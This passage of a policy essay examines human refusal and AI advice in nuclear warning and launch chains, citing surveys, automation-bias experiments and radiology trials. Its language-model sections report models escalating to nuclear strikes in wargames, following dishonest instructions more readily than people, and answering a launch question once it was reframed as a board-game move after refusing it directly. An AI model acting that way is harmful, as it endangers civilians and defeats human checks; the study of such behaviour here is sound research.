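A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it controllable. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). Respecting the chain of command protects the president's authority over AI, but it doesn't require the officers in that chain to form their own view of a warning.

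There are good reasons for a narrow pledge. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy at the White House, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because AI could greatly improve early warning. A ban that broad would rule out software that removes false tracks. China, which rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy, has also accepted the narrow version.

But narrow pledges don't cover someone in Petrov's role. People who call for a human in the loop are presumably thinking of someone like him, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). Petrov had no authority to decide on nuclear use. If a machine had taken his job and passed the alarm to the Soviet leaders as genuine, the US-China formula would still have been satisfied, because the leaders would have kept the decision. NTI (2025), a research organisation that interviewed 32 experts, similarly warns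 that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can make the information people use less reliable.

Vaddi answers that the American system no longer depends on one person refusing to turn a key, because its architecture now prevents anyone from being put in that position. That is reassuring only if its parts can still produce conflicting assessments. Even the broadest of these pledges requires only a human in the loop, not several people judging independently. A system could comply with all of them even if one analyst approved a single program's assessment for every American command centre.

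## Surveys and experiments on refusing an order

A person in the launch chain protects against a mistaken order only if they might refuse it. The US Air Force selects and trains its launch officers to make refusal as unlikely as possible.

### Screening for willingness

New missile officers have typically trained for two to three months at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then for another month or two at their own base, according to University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). They rehearse launches in a simulator, and according to the US Claims Court (1989), only the codes distinguish a real launch from these rehearsals.

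Trainees also had to promise to launch. Steve Jonak, a former second lieutenant, told a school newspaper, The Kirkwood Call (2011), that his class first spent two or three days watching classified films of what the weapons do. Each student then received a form with one sentence on it, a pledge to launch a nuclear weapon on a valid order from the president. The Air Force removed Jonak about two weeks before the course ended.

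Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, expected a promotion when he began missile training in the 1970s. He asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. He had never said he would disobey a lawful order, and asking a question is a milder check than refusing an order. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force removed him from the class and told him that this was beyond his "need to know". He answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". After two years of appeals he had to leave the service, and he became a truck driver.

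Captain Larry Tilley had served four years on a Titan missile crew as an enlisted man when the Air Force sent him, against his wishes, to train as a launch officer. In January 1981 he said that he objected morally to using nuclear weapons offensively. After a briefing taught him that an unprovoked first strike would be against American policy, he said he could turn the key on a valid order. His commanders removed him anyway. They wrote that he would insist on knowing and agreeing with the reasons for a launch, though none of the reports on his interviews recorded such a demand. The Air Force then discharged him.

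The US Claims Court ruled the discharge unlawful because Air Force regulations obliged Tilley to report his doubts and protected him from punishment for having them. But the court did not object to keeping him away from missiles, writing that there was "no room in a missile silo" for hesitation. Its examples of unacceptable conditions included requiring that the missile hit a military target rather than a civilian one. That condition is close to the legal test of distinction, which a nuclear order is supposed to meet.

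An assistant secretary of the Air Force said that 49 missile officers were discharged on such grounds in fiscal years 1979 to 1985. This counts only people who spoke up. The court recognized that without protection, no officer who wanted to stay in the service would be likely to admit to moral qualms, and a lieutenant colonel testified that such qualms were common among trainees. So some officers who pass the screening presumably keep their doubts to themselves. Refusal is probably rarer among launch officers than among other troops, but how rare is hard to find out, because they have good reason to give the expected answer when asked.

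Senior officers can talk about refusal more freely. Robert Kehler, the former head of STRATCOM, told the Senate in 2017 that a commander could refuse an illegal nuclear order. A few months earlier, someone at a conference had asked Admiral Scott Swift, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, what he would do if President Trump ordered a nuclear attack on China. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Swift said he would carry it out, because every member of the military swears to obey the president. The answers are compatible because only the question to Kehler assumed an illegal order. Both men were describing a principle, and neither had to decide within minutes whether a particular order was legal.

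### What service members tell pollsters

Between 13 and 30 June 2025, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops about unlawful orders. In an article reprinted by Talking Points Memo as *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*, the researchers reported that 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment. When asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

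Far more respondents were willing to obey when the researchers described a nuclear order. The lab had also surveyed 750 veterans and serving personnel earlier that month, and UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports the results.

| Respondents | Order described | Would obey |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty troops who received this question first | Drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city | 69% |
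| Active-duty troops who first answered questions about unlawful orders | Drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city | 56% |
| Veterans and serving personnel | Take part in a nuclear bombing of a civilian city | 44% (42% would refuse, 14% "other") |

The 13-point difference between the first two rows is probably not due to chance, if the two groups were of similar size. It suggests that people are more willing to refuse an order when they have just been thinking about the law. A launch crew would have spent the preceding minutes checking codes, so the 69% figure is probably the better guide to how a crew would respond.

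Veterans may explain much of the lower figure in the third row, because they no longer face a court martial for disobedience. In Human Security Lab's survey of a similar group a year earlier, *Military v. Civilian Attitudes Toward Nuclear Use and Legality* (2024), 47% of the military-trained respondents were 65 or older. Some people who answered "other" in 2025 said that it would depend on whether the United States had suffered a nuclear attack first. Many said they would ask for clarification, demand more information or protest up the chain of command, and one planned to "become violently ill". Most of these responses would delay an order without openly refusing it.

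People who believe an act should be illegal don't always say they would refuse to do it. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said that a nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal, and the military-trained group agreed, according to UMass Amherst. If that group's opinions were the same a year later, at least 27% of them both held this view and would have taken part in such a strike, since the 83% who held the view and the 44% who would have taken part add up to 127%.

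The surveys probably overstate how often a launch officer would refuse. They covered service members in general, most of whom had never been screened for willingness to launch. They also described the target as a civilian city, but a launch officer who doesn't know that his missile is aimed at a city can't refuse for that reason.

### Public support for a nuclear strike

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, another political scientist, tested how strongly ordinary Americans object to nuclear use. They described an imaginary war with Iran in which the United States could either invade, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), he told a Harvard audience that approval was about the same when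 the strike would kill 100,000. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) took the results as evidence against a moral taboo on using nuclear weapons or killing civilians.

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in 2024 with 2,957 American adults and varied the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war continued. When the scenario gave no number, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When the expected toll was 40,000 American deaths, 50% did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

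The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference between these figures and Sagan's 60%. His figure is the share of people who approved of a strike, while Slovic and colleagues made people choose between a strike and continuing the war. Approving a strike is closer to a launch officer's situation, because he only has to go along with a choice somebody else has made.

Slovic and colleagues scored respondents on eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. Respondents who held at least five were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who held one or none. Differences between Republicans and Democrats mostly disappeared among people with similar scores. A missile force's willingness to launch could therefore depend partly on who volunteers for it, even before any screening.

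Total support for a nuclear strike rose when respondents who had considered only the 2-million-death strike could choose the smaller one as well. Presidents also receive a list of strike options, and an adviser who might object to a strike on its own could accept it as the moderate choice on the list.

The participants in these experiments received no orders, but many Americans in this scenario supported a strike after reading a short news article. This weakens the hope that most people would refuse an order to use nuclear weapons because it seemed obviously wrong.

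### From an answer to an act

Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab in Massachusetts, says in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* that whether troops would actually disobey is a "murkier question." The classic evidence that people overestimate disobedience comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In his experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, a man in a laboratory coat told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Students who heard the plan beforehand expected at most 3% of volunteers to continue to the highest voltage, but 26 of 40 did in the first published experiment.

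Critics have since questioned how many of the volunteers believed the shocks were real. A launch officer also faces different pressures. He has a partner beside him and a legal duty that the volunteers lacked. But he cannot see or hear the people he would kill, and Milgram found that volunteers obeyed more when the victim was out of sight.

One person's refusal can lead others to refuse. In one of Milgram's variations, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. The criminologist Eva Whitehead found the same tendency in real cases of troops disobeying illegal orders, according to Talking Points Memo. A launch officer who refuses could therefore lead his partner to refuse too, but he has little chance of influencing the other crews in their separate bunkers.

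The survey figures imply that refusals would give little protection at a Minuteman base. If 31% of officers refused, which is everyone in the first group who did not say they would obey, and they decided independently, about 52% of crews would refuse, because both members of a crew have to act. Any two of the five crews in a squadron can launch its missiles, so the order would fail only about 22% of the time. If 44% of officers refused, it would fail about half the time. If screening had reduced the share to 5%, it would fail about once in 2,400 attempts. The calculation leaves out the aircraft that can launch the missiles without the crews.

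Individual willingness to refuse matters much more at posts that nobody can easily bypass, such as that of a submarine captain.

### Machines and dishonest instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared how people and machines respond to improper instructions, using tasks where participants could cheat for small stakes. In the main task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls, which gave them a reason to lie. In another task, they reported income for tax.

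People cheated more when a machine did the reporting for them. According to a summary by Disabled World, which counts 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants, about 95% of people were honest when they did the task themselves, but only 12–16% were when they set a goal for the machine. An earlier version of the research, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, notes that people asked for more cheating when they could get it without telling the machine what to do.

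Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, then compared how human agents and language models carried them out. The models were far more likely than the people to follow fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task made the models comply with such instructions less often, but usually did not stop them completely.

A cheating game can't show how often an officer would refuse to launch. Its participants had not trained for months to obey, faced no court martial, and killed nobody by doing as they were told. Its results apply better to staff work than to launching. If a leader wanted an unlawful strike today, planners and lawyers would have to prepare it, and some of them might object. A language model in their place might do the work without objecting. The leader might also ask for more, since he could give the software a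 general aim without describing the strike to another person. This extrapolates from die rolls, but it points to a danger that surveys of refusal miss because they assume the order has already been given.

Launch equipment has never had a way to judge an order, but designers could try to build refusal into military software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, ask whether systems that control dangerous weapons can permit disobedience like Petrov's. They suggest that if this would be too risky, perhaps nobody should build such systems. A machine that may refuse a bad order may also refuse a valid one, which is the always/never problem again. The air force that dismissed Hering for asking whether an order was lawful also seems unlikely to adopt a machine that checks whether orders are lawful.

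### Refusal as a restraint on rulers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the need for human soldiers and police restrains governments. A ruler cannot antagonise the security forces too much, because they could overthrow him or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as organisations. Automating the security forces, the paper argues, would weaken both restraints and could leave citizens with no effective way to resist.

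This argument is strong for soldiers facing a crowd, because the ruler needs thousands of them, they can see what they are doing, and they come from the population he wants them to shoot at. A nuclear launch needs few people, who never see their victims and may not know who those victims are. The United States has already weakened this restraint without AI, by screening its crews and building ways to bypass them. Replacing the remaining launch officers would therefore remove less protection than the general argument suggests, and less than replacing the commanders, planners and lawyers who know what an order is for.

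Those who argue for independence in the security forces tend to understate the risk that officials free to refuse a ruler's reckless order will use the same freedom to move against him. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, did this in August 1991, when they joined other senior officials in a coup against President Mikhail Gorbachev. They isolated him at his holiday residence in Crimea and declared a state of emergency, but the coup collapsed within three days.

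In the usual account of the coup, the heads of the strategic rocket forces, the navy and the air force privately agreed not to obey a nuclear order from its leaders. This is supposed to be the best example of nuclear commanders restraining a ruler. The claim is plausible but hard to verify, because officers would hardly have put such an agreement on paper. The evidence is what they and their colleagues said after the coup had failed, when it was to their advantage to have opposed it. No nuclear order from the plotters is known, so at most the commanders stated an intention to refuse, as the troops in the surveys did.

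Their agreement might not have prevented a launch, because the General Staff could reportedly fire missiles without the rocket forces' commander. Requiring the defence minister's consent to a first strike was no protection either, since he was one of the plotters. Records from the General Staff's command posts might show whether anyone disconnected the launch system during those three days, and they would be better evidence than the commanders' recollections.

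The conduct of conventional forces during the coup supports the argument better. Officers of the KGB's special forces later said that they had refused to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. They too had reason to embellish their accounts, but the crowds outside the building could see that the assault never came.

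## Experiments with people and language models as crisis advisers

Launch crews have the last chance to stop a mistaken launch. Much earlier in the chain, an officer has to accept or reject a machine's assessment of a possible attack. Researchers have tested how people respond to machine advice, but in tasks involving aircraft rather than missile warnings. Other experiments had language models, the programs behind chatbots, act as advisers or leaders in a fictional crisis.

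### Cadets and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with more.

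Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to future army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier (2022) survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

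Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, going by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten test rounds, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to work out the answer. They gave a first answer, then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. A note described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in training. About half the recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong.

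| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easy rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

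The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but a similar ratio.) Cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was not (4.6%), but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Neither factor had much effect on the public.

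The 8.3% and 18.2% in the table are the most useful figures for a warning centre because they apply to cases in which the machine was wrong. The cadets' 8.3% is uncertain, with a 95% range from 4.4% to 12.1%, because they switched to a wrong AI answer only 20 times.

The figures for algorithm aversion look unreliable. Advice was correct in about half the rounds, so an aversion rate of 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The figures probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, because the totals, 516 rounds for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, roughly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. People who were right from the start would then count as averse even though they had nothing to change. If so, the study can't support its conclusion that people reject good advice more often than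 they accept bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more discerning, but say they can't prove it. Their own analysis gives some reason for doubt. The cadets did know more about AI, but neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. (The test looked for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the 2023 study.)

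Skill is another possible explanation. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but practice had no time limit, so the adjustment may be incomplete. The study is moderate evidence that young officers resist bad advice on a simple task better than their civilian peers, and weak evidence about why.

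### From aircraft to missile warnings

Warning officers have minutes, which is more time than the cadets had, and they can telephone another command post. This should make them better at catching errors if they have something other than the machine's output to check.

The cadets had other advantages. They committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer may never form a separate opinion if software has already merged and rated the data on the screen. The cadets' adviser was also wrong about half the time, and in the easy rounds they could spot its errors. Warning software might be right for years before its first serious error. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving the software could therefore make its remaining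 mistakes harder to catch.

The cadets' results don't support a rate as high as the 80% assumed in the invented example of three officers who share one program. But their 8% is probably lower than the rate would be in a warning centre, because the conditions strongly favoured the cadets.

The effect of real consequences is harder to predict. Horowitz and Kahn note that in earlier research people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. Such caution would help against a false alarm, but it can also be deadly when the machine is right. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead.

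The aircraft task could not reproduce how rare real attacks are. Each cadet saw ten aircraft in about 12 minutes and knew that any of them might be hostile, whereas a warning officer may spend a career without seeing an attack. The experiment also tested only whether people act on a wrong recommendation. It did not test whether they fail to act when the machine raises no alarm, which is how an officer who relied on software would miss a real attack.

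The most important difference is that the cadets worked alone. Knowing how often one officer follows a wrong recommendation is not enough to predict how often three officers with the same display would all follow it. The three might discuss it and find the error, or the first officer's acceptance might persuade the other two.

Kahn and colleagues also point out that an organisation can cause the same harm even when its operators are unbiased. If standard procedures require people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them. Petrov's rules did this by ranking the computer's output above what his operators could see. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. An automated aid made an error, and established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. Training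 individual operators to be sceptical would not have changed that practice.

### Language models playing leaders

Language models could affect a nuclear crisis by drafting options and briefings, as some staff tools already do for conventional operations. Early experiments gave them more power. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

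Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, summarises the study as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues' own wording is weaker. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes them as saying that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on changes to the scenario.

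Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran the best-known recent experiment. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

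At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

The game's rules help explain this. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually have lost territory. The models' briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dangerously willing to take risks. The results show that these models will escalate when escalation wins, but are weak evidence of what they would recommend to a president who wanted to avoid a war.

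The simulation included accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of an accident, which replaced it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. Kennedy had a similar problem when a general in Cuba shot down the U-2 and Washington assumed that Moscow had ordered it. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. There were three all-out nuclear attacks, two of which happened because accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

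People in a real chain of command can also soften or stop an order, as when an adviser talks a leader out of a strike or an officer refuses to act. Payne's game contained accidents that made matters worse but no people who could have prevented them. A version with subordinates who could question or delay an order would come much closer to testing what checkpoints do.

### The same model in different tests

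*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Washington research institute and the company Scale AI, put language models in the role of adviser. Two international-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. In the 76 about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

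None of the eight models recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of escalation answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%, depending on the model. Payne, Touchent (a language researcher in Paris), and Jensen and colleagues all tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Test | Role of GPT-5.2 | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, games with no deadline | Leader | 17% of games |
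| Payne, games with a deadline | Leader | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Touchent | Adviser | 93–100% of runs |

Some of the difference arises because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. A 2% chance on each turn would add up to about 33% over 20 turns, so Payne's 17% is compatible with the figure from Jensen and colleagues, but the results of his deadline games are not. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios.

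Touchent's task made a nuclear launch attractive. A model advised the only country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a board game, where a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. According to the prompt, the country's leaders expected to win. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality.

Touchent chose a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models he tested answered when the question was posed as a move in a game. An official who wanted a recommendation could reframe the question in the same way, so a language model's refusal is a weak checkpoint. A model that accepts a task may also be more compliant than a person would be, as Köbis and colleagues found with instructions to cheat.

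The language of the prompt changed some models' advice. When the country was already winning and a strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese, and 100% in French and Portuguese. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the English prompt and told it to write its analysis in English, which it would presumably have done anyway, its launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. When told to write the analysis in Japanese, it launched in 37% of runs. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most or nearly all runs in every language.

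Other changes to prompts have had mixed effects. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues found that each model's general pattern of escalation mostly stayed the same when they removed the messages between countries, the history or the stated goals. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising early results from two simple measures that require little expertise, but the experiment used one small model without safety training, in a single 14-day wargame.

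In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on how the crisis was framed. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in strategy as well as prejudice. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake, and that a nuclear strike was possible, raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points.

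Models also sometimes changed their advice when only the order of the options changed. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. A staff officer who wanted support for a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model gave it, and the leader might see only the last answer. Consistency alone would not solve the problem, since Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

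Researchers have very little evidence on whether people would do better than language models. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and Payne's game had no human players. Slovic and colleagues found in a survey about a war with Iran that people are not reliably restrained either. Researchers still need to compare the models with experienced officers and advisers answering the same questions.

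### What these games cannot measure

None of these language-model experiments asked a model to judge whether a reported attack was real. A model's tendency to recommend restraint or nuclear threats in a wargame may not show how well it would assess an alarm or summarise sensor reports. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. That applies here because software that tracks missiles and a program that drafts advice fail in different ways.

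The results also go out of date quickly. Payne published in February 2026 and the other two studies appeared in August, but each used a different version of Claude Sonnet. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its behaviour again. The percentages matter less than the finding that a model's advice can depend on details nobody intended as policy.

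### An experiment on the whole chain

Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, and Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams. No published experiment seems to have tested a whole warning chain with and without AI. Such an experiment could use serving or retired officers as sensor analysts, duty officers and senior advisers, with an experienced official playing the leader. Including a launch crew would add little, since the crew would see only a valid code.

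The organisers would assign teams at random to one of three versions of the chain. In the first, officers would see each sensor's data separately and write their own summaries. In the second, one program would merge the data and rate the threat for every post, and a language model would draft the briefings. In the third, only some posts would have the program. Teams would work many routine shifts, so that those with the program learned to rely on it before its first serious mistake. Some alarms would be false and others would signal real attacks, and some would arrive during a simulated crisis.

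The main result would be how often a false alarm reached the leader as a confident warning, compared with how often each officer made a mistake. The organisers should also record how often warning of a real attack reached the leader, how many minutes the leader had left, and whether the briefing still included an analyst's doubts. If an officer in Petrov's position reported a probable malfunction and a language model reduced this to "one sensor report under review", the leader would miss the most useful information the chain could provide.

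Good software would rarely make serious errors, so waiting for them to occur naturally would take too long. The organisers could instead choose false alarms that the program was known to get wrong. If the invented figures were right, about half of these alarms would get past three officers who shared the program, and almost none would get past three independent officers. Twenty teams in each version would be enough to see a difference that large. The organisers could measure the software's error rate separately on recorded sensor data, which would need far more cases but no officers, and then combine the two figures.

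Participants would still know that no real missiles were coming, and the commands best able to run the experiment would probably keep the results secret. Civilian researchers could run a version with air-traffic controllers or power-grid operators, who also watch for rare emergencies. This version could show whether a shared program makes trained colleagues fail together, though it would not measure NORAD's error rate.

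## Ways to keep several independent human judgments

An organisation that wants several independent judgments of a warning must decide who judges it, in what order and from what data, and who may stop the warning. There seems to be no public test of these choices in a nuclear warning centre. The best evidence comes from medicine, where people who read X-rays also look for something rare and increasingly have software to help them.

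### Judging before the machine does

The simplest design changes only the order of events. Analysts look at the sensor data and record what they think it shows and how sure they are before they see the program's rating. The next post receives both the analysts' judgment and the rating. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's output along with the X-ray, and eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing it. The radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. Among the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who diagnosed first did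 slightly better when the AI was wrong (66% correct against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was usually right, so overall accuracy was about the same.

How alike the judgments are matters more for a chain of checkpoints. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the radiologists who judged first scored 0.49 and the others 0.55. The lower score is better here, but the gap nearly vanished in the cases where the AI was probably wrong, which are the cases that matter to a warning centre.

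Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so judging first did not take longer. But the radiologists who judged first revised only about 5% of their diagnoses when they disagreed with the AI, and they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion in those disagreements. An analyst that stubborn could dismiss a real attack, so it would be safer to send both the analyst's judgment and the AI's up the chain than to make the analyst choose between them.

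The study was small, and the wider evidence is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit first reduces automation bias more reliably than showing them explanations, at least in one-off decisions. But three measures meant to interrupt automatic acceptance failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports that experts who decide first use AI advice less, even when it is more accurate than they are. The measures that work best also tend to annoy people, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A bored analyst could satisfy the rule by entering "uncertain" every time.

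In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that checking an AI's warning could use up all the time the AI saved. Analysts who form their own view while the AI is still running avoid some of that delay.

### Separate sensors and separate software

Having people judge first achieves little if a program has already merged the data they see. A stronger design gives each team its own sensors and software, so that one fault cannot mislead them all.

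Giving each officer a separate program helps more when the programs make different mistakes. In the earlier invented example, three officers who shared one program let through a mistaken launch every 39 years. If they had separate programs that were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, the interval would be about 4,900 years. If half of each program's mistakes were common to all three, it would be 78 years.

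Programs from different contractors could easily overlap that much if the contractors trained them on the same records of past launches. Buying from three suppliers is therefore not enough, and a buyer should also test the programs on the same difficult cases to see which cases they all get wrong.

The design costs money, and each team sees less because it has only part of the data. Someone also has to reconcile conflicting reports, which takes minutes. A cheaper version has one team work without the program, which removes most of the added risk in the same example.

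### What one objection should do

Another possible rule lets any one post send a warning back for review, but no post can launch weapons on its own.

Breast screening has a similar rule. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may then have to decide, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, software acted as a third reader, and the radiologists could not see its results. A high enough risk score sent the case to the conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the conventional method. Screening programmes let one reader's suspicion trigger a review because they mainly fear missing a cancer. A warning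 centre that feared false alarms would instead review an alert whenever one reader doubted it.

A badly designed review could make matters worse. In the earlier example of three officers who each pass 10% of false alarms, allowing any of them to block a warning let through only 0.1% of false alarms but also blocked 14% of genuine warnings. Suppose instead that an objection sends the warning to one senior officer who is no better than the others. About 99% of genuine warnings then get through, but so do 10% of false alarms, because nearly every false alarm draws an objection, which leaves the decision to that one person.

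The review therefore has to use evidence the objecting officer did not have, such as data from a different kind of sensor or a call to the radar site. It also needs a time limit, after which the warning could go to the leader with the objection attached, so that one doubtful officer cannot keep the leader from learning of a real attack. An enemy who knew the rule could still jam a sensor to provoke an objection and gain a few minutes.

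### When AI replaced a second reader

Sweden's MASAI trial tested having software take over part of a human double check. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists with detection. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

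The figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women without cancer wrongly flagged | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that screening missed and that appeared within about two years, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
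| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance, but the trial had enough cases to rule out a miss rate more than 20% higher with AI. No analysis has measured breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra detections are a real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

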